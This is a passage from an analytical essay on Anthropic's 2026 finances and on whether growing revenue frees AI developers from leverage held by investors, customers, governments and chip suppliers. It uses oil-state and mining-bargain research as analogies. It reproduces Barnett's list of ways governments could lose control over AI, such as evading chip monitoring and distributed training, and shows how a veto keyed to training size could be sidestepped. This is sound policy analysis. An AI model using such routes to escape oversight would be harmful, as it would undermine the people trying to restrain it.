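Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion. Excluding computing and a $2 billion non-cash donation charge, they were about $5.6 billion, or $22.5 billion a year. At its current size, that would leave Anthropic about $45.3 billion a year to pay for computing.

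If Anthropic never grew again, by the end of 2030 it would have about $193 billion from its business to pay bills of $451.6 billion, leaving a gap of $259 billion. Using the October prospectus, Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand, and the listing brought in about $117 billion more, making $248 billion in total. Anthropic would have to find only about $11 billion elsewhere in more than four years.

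This rough calculation leaves out some likely bills. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments outside the official total. If all of that fell due before 2031, the shortfall without growth could reach $186 billion. But if Anthropic's other costs stayed the same, it could cover the average yearly bill in the most expensive period with slightly more than twice its current revenue. Its revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter.

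An investor who hopes to win a say in how Anthropic is run by withholding money may therefore have to wait years for the chance, unless the company's revenue falls or it decides to spend much more.

### What revenue replaces and what it leaves

Revenue mainly reduces an AI firm's need to sell new shares. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing, so it had to sell shares to pay for it. A year later, it spent 55 percent of its revenue on computing (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Shareholders cannot use money they have already invested as leverage, because they can no longer withhold it.

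Anthropic depends more on its customers. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that as of June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services, much less than Anthropic owes its suppliers.

Customers' money is essential, and they can often withhold it easily by switching to another model. But they would struggle to act together, since more than 11,900 of them spend at least $100,000 a year. They have used their position to get lower prices. New model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. A group of banks or hospitals could also ask for outside checks on new models, but they would have to want those checks enough to accept a worse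 product if Anthropic refused.

Lenders matter more too, because a company with steady sales can borrow against that revenue. Several of Anthropic's lenders are also its suppliers. Amazon, for example, holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic, and when they mature it can choose to collect by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements. This right protects repayment but, like most loan terms, gives the lender little influence over a borrower who pays on time.

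Money helps less with physical shortages. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic typically arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. If factories can make only a limited number of chips this year, a richer developer can outbid a poorer one, but they can't both get more. When all developers get richer at once, they bid up the price of chips, and the extra money goes to the chipmakers.

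A developer also cannot buy permission that a government refuses to give. Revenue may even strengthen the government's threat, because a laboratory with no customers has no sales to lose. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would lose about $184 million in sales for each day that an order stopped all its services. Savings would help Anthropic survive a long dispute, but its customers might leave before it ended.

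Premise 5 is therefore weakest for investors and strongest for those who control permits or scarce equipment. The latter should keep their leverage even after developers stop needing outside money, but they still have to want shared control and ask for it.

### Rulers who live on oil

Political scientists have studied a similar change in governments. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, so its rulers have less need to bargain with taxpayers. In England, by contrast, Parliament gained a say because the Crown kept needing money from it.

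In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He found that states more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, including outside the Middle East. He suggested three explanations: oil lets governments tax little and spend generously, it pays for police and soldiers, and it can bring wealth without the changes in education and work that usually help people organise.

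More income does not necessarily make a ruler less willing to bargain. In the earlier example, a king dropped a war worth 15 to him because peace would bring in 18 more from his merchants. If he strikes oil and still values every coin as before, he will make the same choice. He goes to war only if he is now rich enough that extra coins matter less to him. If each extra coin is worth half as much to him, the merchants' 18 is worth 9, less than the war, and they lose their influence. A frontier developer such as Anthropic could likewise earn far more than it does today and still care a great deal about the next billion dollars.

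In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged Ross's result. Oil states differ from other states in many ways, so comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark is a poor way to measure oil's effect on either. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, some from the nineteenth century, and found that they generally did not become more authoritarian as their resource income rose.

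Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using Haber and Menaldo's own data. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then took over the industry and kept more of it. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to change over time, they found that it had hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. This seems a good answer to the challenge, though a pattern found only in recent decades is weaker evidence of a general law.

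Their explanation also suggests that the share of income a developer keeps is a better measure of its independence than revenue. Nvidia has a gross margin of about 75 percent, while Anthropic roughly breaks even. The developers look more like oil states before the 1970s, which had a valuable product but lost much of the profit to foreign companies. Developers could become more independent if chips got cheaper or they designed more of their own.

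The timing of the money matters too. Rules adopted early can last through a boom, but they still need people who are able to defend them. Norway was a democracy with strong institutions before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it remains one, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to secure rights over an AI developer before it grows rich. Venezuela had been an oil-rich democracy for four decades, but Hugo Chávez, elected in 1998, used oil money to help concentrate power in the presidency.

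### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the rentier argument to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. They expect AI to do more and more of the work people now do. Governments and companies would then get their income from AI systems and have less reason to pay for people's education or listen to their demands. As a remedy, Drago and Laine favour spreading AI's abilities widely, strengthening democratic institutions and guarding against catastrophe.

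The essays are mostly about workers and citizens, but the same reasoning applies to a developer's own staff. OpenAI's employees were able to reverse Altman's dismissal in 2023 because the company could not replace them. Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus, as quoted by Rijo, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. If models do most of the research, a threat by 700 researchers to resign will put much less pressure on a board.

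The loss of leverage is still a forecast. No frontier developer runs without people, and none has an income like an oil state's. Oil exporters sell much the same product, and their buyers usually have few substitutes for it. Anthropic has to persuade businesses to keep using Claude when they could quickly switch to a rival's model. The comparison with oil states would fit better if one developer got so far ahead that its customers had no good alternative.

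### After the mine is built

The economist Raymond Vernon described a different change in bargaining power, which he called the obsolescing bargain, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A mining company can demand low taxes before it invests, because the host government needs its money and skills, and other countries have ore too. After digging the mine, the company can't move it, and the government learns how the industry works. The government can then raise taxes, insist on a share of ownership or take over the mine.

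Chile's copper industry is the classic case. American companies owned the largest mines, and the government gradually raised their taxes, bought majority stakes in the late 1960s and nationalised the mines in 1971. The oil nationalisations that Andersen and Ross emphasise followed a similar course.

A cloud provider that builds a data centre for a single developer loses leverage once it has spent the money, like the mining company in Vernon's account. Take-or-pay commitments protect the provider while they run, but the developer may have the stronger bargaining position when they expire. Microsoft's experience with OpenAI partly fits this, since OpenAI won back rights after Microsoft had built much of what it needed. But OpenAI had also found other suppliers, so we can't attribute the change to Vernon's mechanism alone.

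In dealings with governments, the developer is in the mining company's position. A state that competes for a data centre today may be able to set terms once it is built and the developer relies on it. Anthropic Direct should make Anthropic more independent of rival cloud companies, but it also ties the company to particular sites and to the governments that regulate them. Local authorities that freeze their rules for a project, as Frederick County did, give up some of this later leverage.

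Stephen Kobrin tested Vernon's idea on manufacturing in *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries* (1987) and found little evidence that foreign manufacturers steadily lost bargaining power the way mining companies did. A company whose technology keeps changing can hold back the next version, so the host country still needs the company.

AI infrastructure resembles both industries. Land, buildings and power lines stay in place for decades, but chips fall behind newer ones within a few years. A host government that seized a data centre would soon own outdated hardware, unless Nvidia agreed to sell it newer chips and Washington allowed the sale. For the same reason, a chipmaker can expect to keep its leverage over even a very rich developer, as long as each new generation of chips is much better than the last.

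### Training with fewer chips

A developer might also escape its suppliers by needing less from them. *The Closing Window*, whose author is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the factor is *a*, the number of chips needed after *t* years is

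$$N_t = \frac{N_0}{a^t}$$

Take the earlier example of 40,000 chips that perform about 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The number needed to train an equally capable model in the same time would fall like this:

| Yearly improvement | Now | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 40,000 | 13,333 | 4,444 | 1,481 |
| 10 times | 40,000 | 4,000 | 400 | 40 |
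| 60 times | 40,000 | 667 | 11 | Less than 1 |

The rate is so uncertain that, three years from now, a regulator could still look for large data centres if the slowest rate holds, but would have to look for a single machine if the fastest does.

Outsiders have also overestimated how much computing it takes to train the newest models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier. A law that applied only to training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, would not have covered them.

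But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it for experiments, the final training run and serving customers. They can also use a more efficient method to build a better model instead of buying fewer chips, and Anthropic's commitments suggest it expects to do this. Falling compute requirements therefore help newcomers reach last year's level more than they free the leaders from their suppliers.

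Shared control of one company, such as a veto over Anthropic, protects the public less if dozens of other groups can train a similarly dangerous model two years later. Some of those groups may have no investors, landlords or cloud contracts that anyone could use to restrain them.

Hardware is also likely to spread. Barnett expects the number of chips outside the largest data centres to rise unless governments act, even if most computing power stays in a few places. States that foresee restrictions might stockpile chips or refuse to let inspectors into military sites. Developers might also learn to train one large model across many sites, each too small to attract attention. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, and one that needs 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train may run on a few.

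AI that designs chips would mostly reduce the leverage of chip designers. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its system for improving computer code, had found a way to simplify a circuit for one of Google's future AI chips. Better tools of this kind could help developers replace Nvidia's designs with their own. But they'd still need TSMC to make the chips and ASML's machines to print them, and new manufacturing methods have taken decades to mature. Developers will probably stop needing outside chip designers well before they stop needing outside factories.

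### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how easily they could undo each one:

| Barnett's judgement | Ways of losing control |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Developers evade monitoring of their chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspection; penalties are too weak to deter |
| Difficult to reverse | Existing chips spread out of sight; new chip production becomes hard to track; training across many sites improves; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; relations between states change |
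| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms improve; new kinds of AI need less computing to train; someone develops or releases a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases AI that acts on its own |

These are the judgements of one researcher from an institute that has long warned about advanced AI, and he does not claim to have measured them. The order is still plausible, because a legislature can limit a rich company's political spending or increase a fine, but it can't make every engineer forget a more efficient training method or collect every downloaded copy of a model's weights.

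If Barnett is right, revenue is a less permanent threat to outside control than knowledge is. A developer's profits can disappear in a recession, a state can tax them, and Barnett thinks governments could reverse the influence they buy. Algorithmic progress can't be reversed in these ways, and it can make other losses of control worse. For example, untracked chips become more dangerous as better algorithms let each chip do more.

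Some of these losses would also reduce the value of rights that remain legally valid. Suppose a developer gave an outside body a permanent veto over training runs above a certain size. After several years of better algorithms, the developer could train its strongest models below that size without breaking the agreement. A veto over models above a certain level of ability would remain more effective, but someone would have to measure that ability before release, and perhaps during training.

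### Ambitions that grow with income

The strongest reason to expect continued dependence is that frontier developers tend to spend what they earn and then seek more funding. OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third. Its adjusted loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, so its costs must have grown by about $4.1 billion. It lost less per dollar of sales but needed more outside money than before.

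Anthropic has been more cautious. Amodei has said it plans its computing around a scenario near the bottom tenth of its growth forecasts, so it can still pay if demand falls short. But its total commitments rose by $5.5 billion in the eight days between two November filings, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more computing than it has ordered. He also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. That would give it a reason to keep buying computing as long as they do.

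Whether a developer outgrows its need for outside money depends on whether its income grows faster than its spending. Suppose it earns 60 and spends 70 in its first year, with 250 in savings. If both double every year, the annual shortfall grows from 10 to 20, 40, 80 and then 160, and the savings run out in the fifth year. If income doubles but spending grows by only half each year, the developer earns 120 and spends 105 in the second year and no longer needs outside money.

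A race between developers makes the first path more likely, because each fears what its rivals will do with the computing power it doesn't buy. An agreement to slow down would make the second more likely. It might make AI safer but also reduce investors' leverage over the developers that signed it.

If developers' ambitions grow, governments and the most specialised suppliers should keep their leverage, because a developer that wants ten times as many chips will need factories, power stations and permits however much it earns. Investors would regain leverage only if the developer spent more than it earned at a time when few others wanted to lend to it or buy its shares. OpenAI came close to that position in late 2026, and the investors who held back wanted a lower price.
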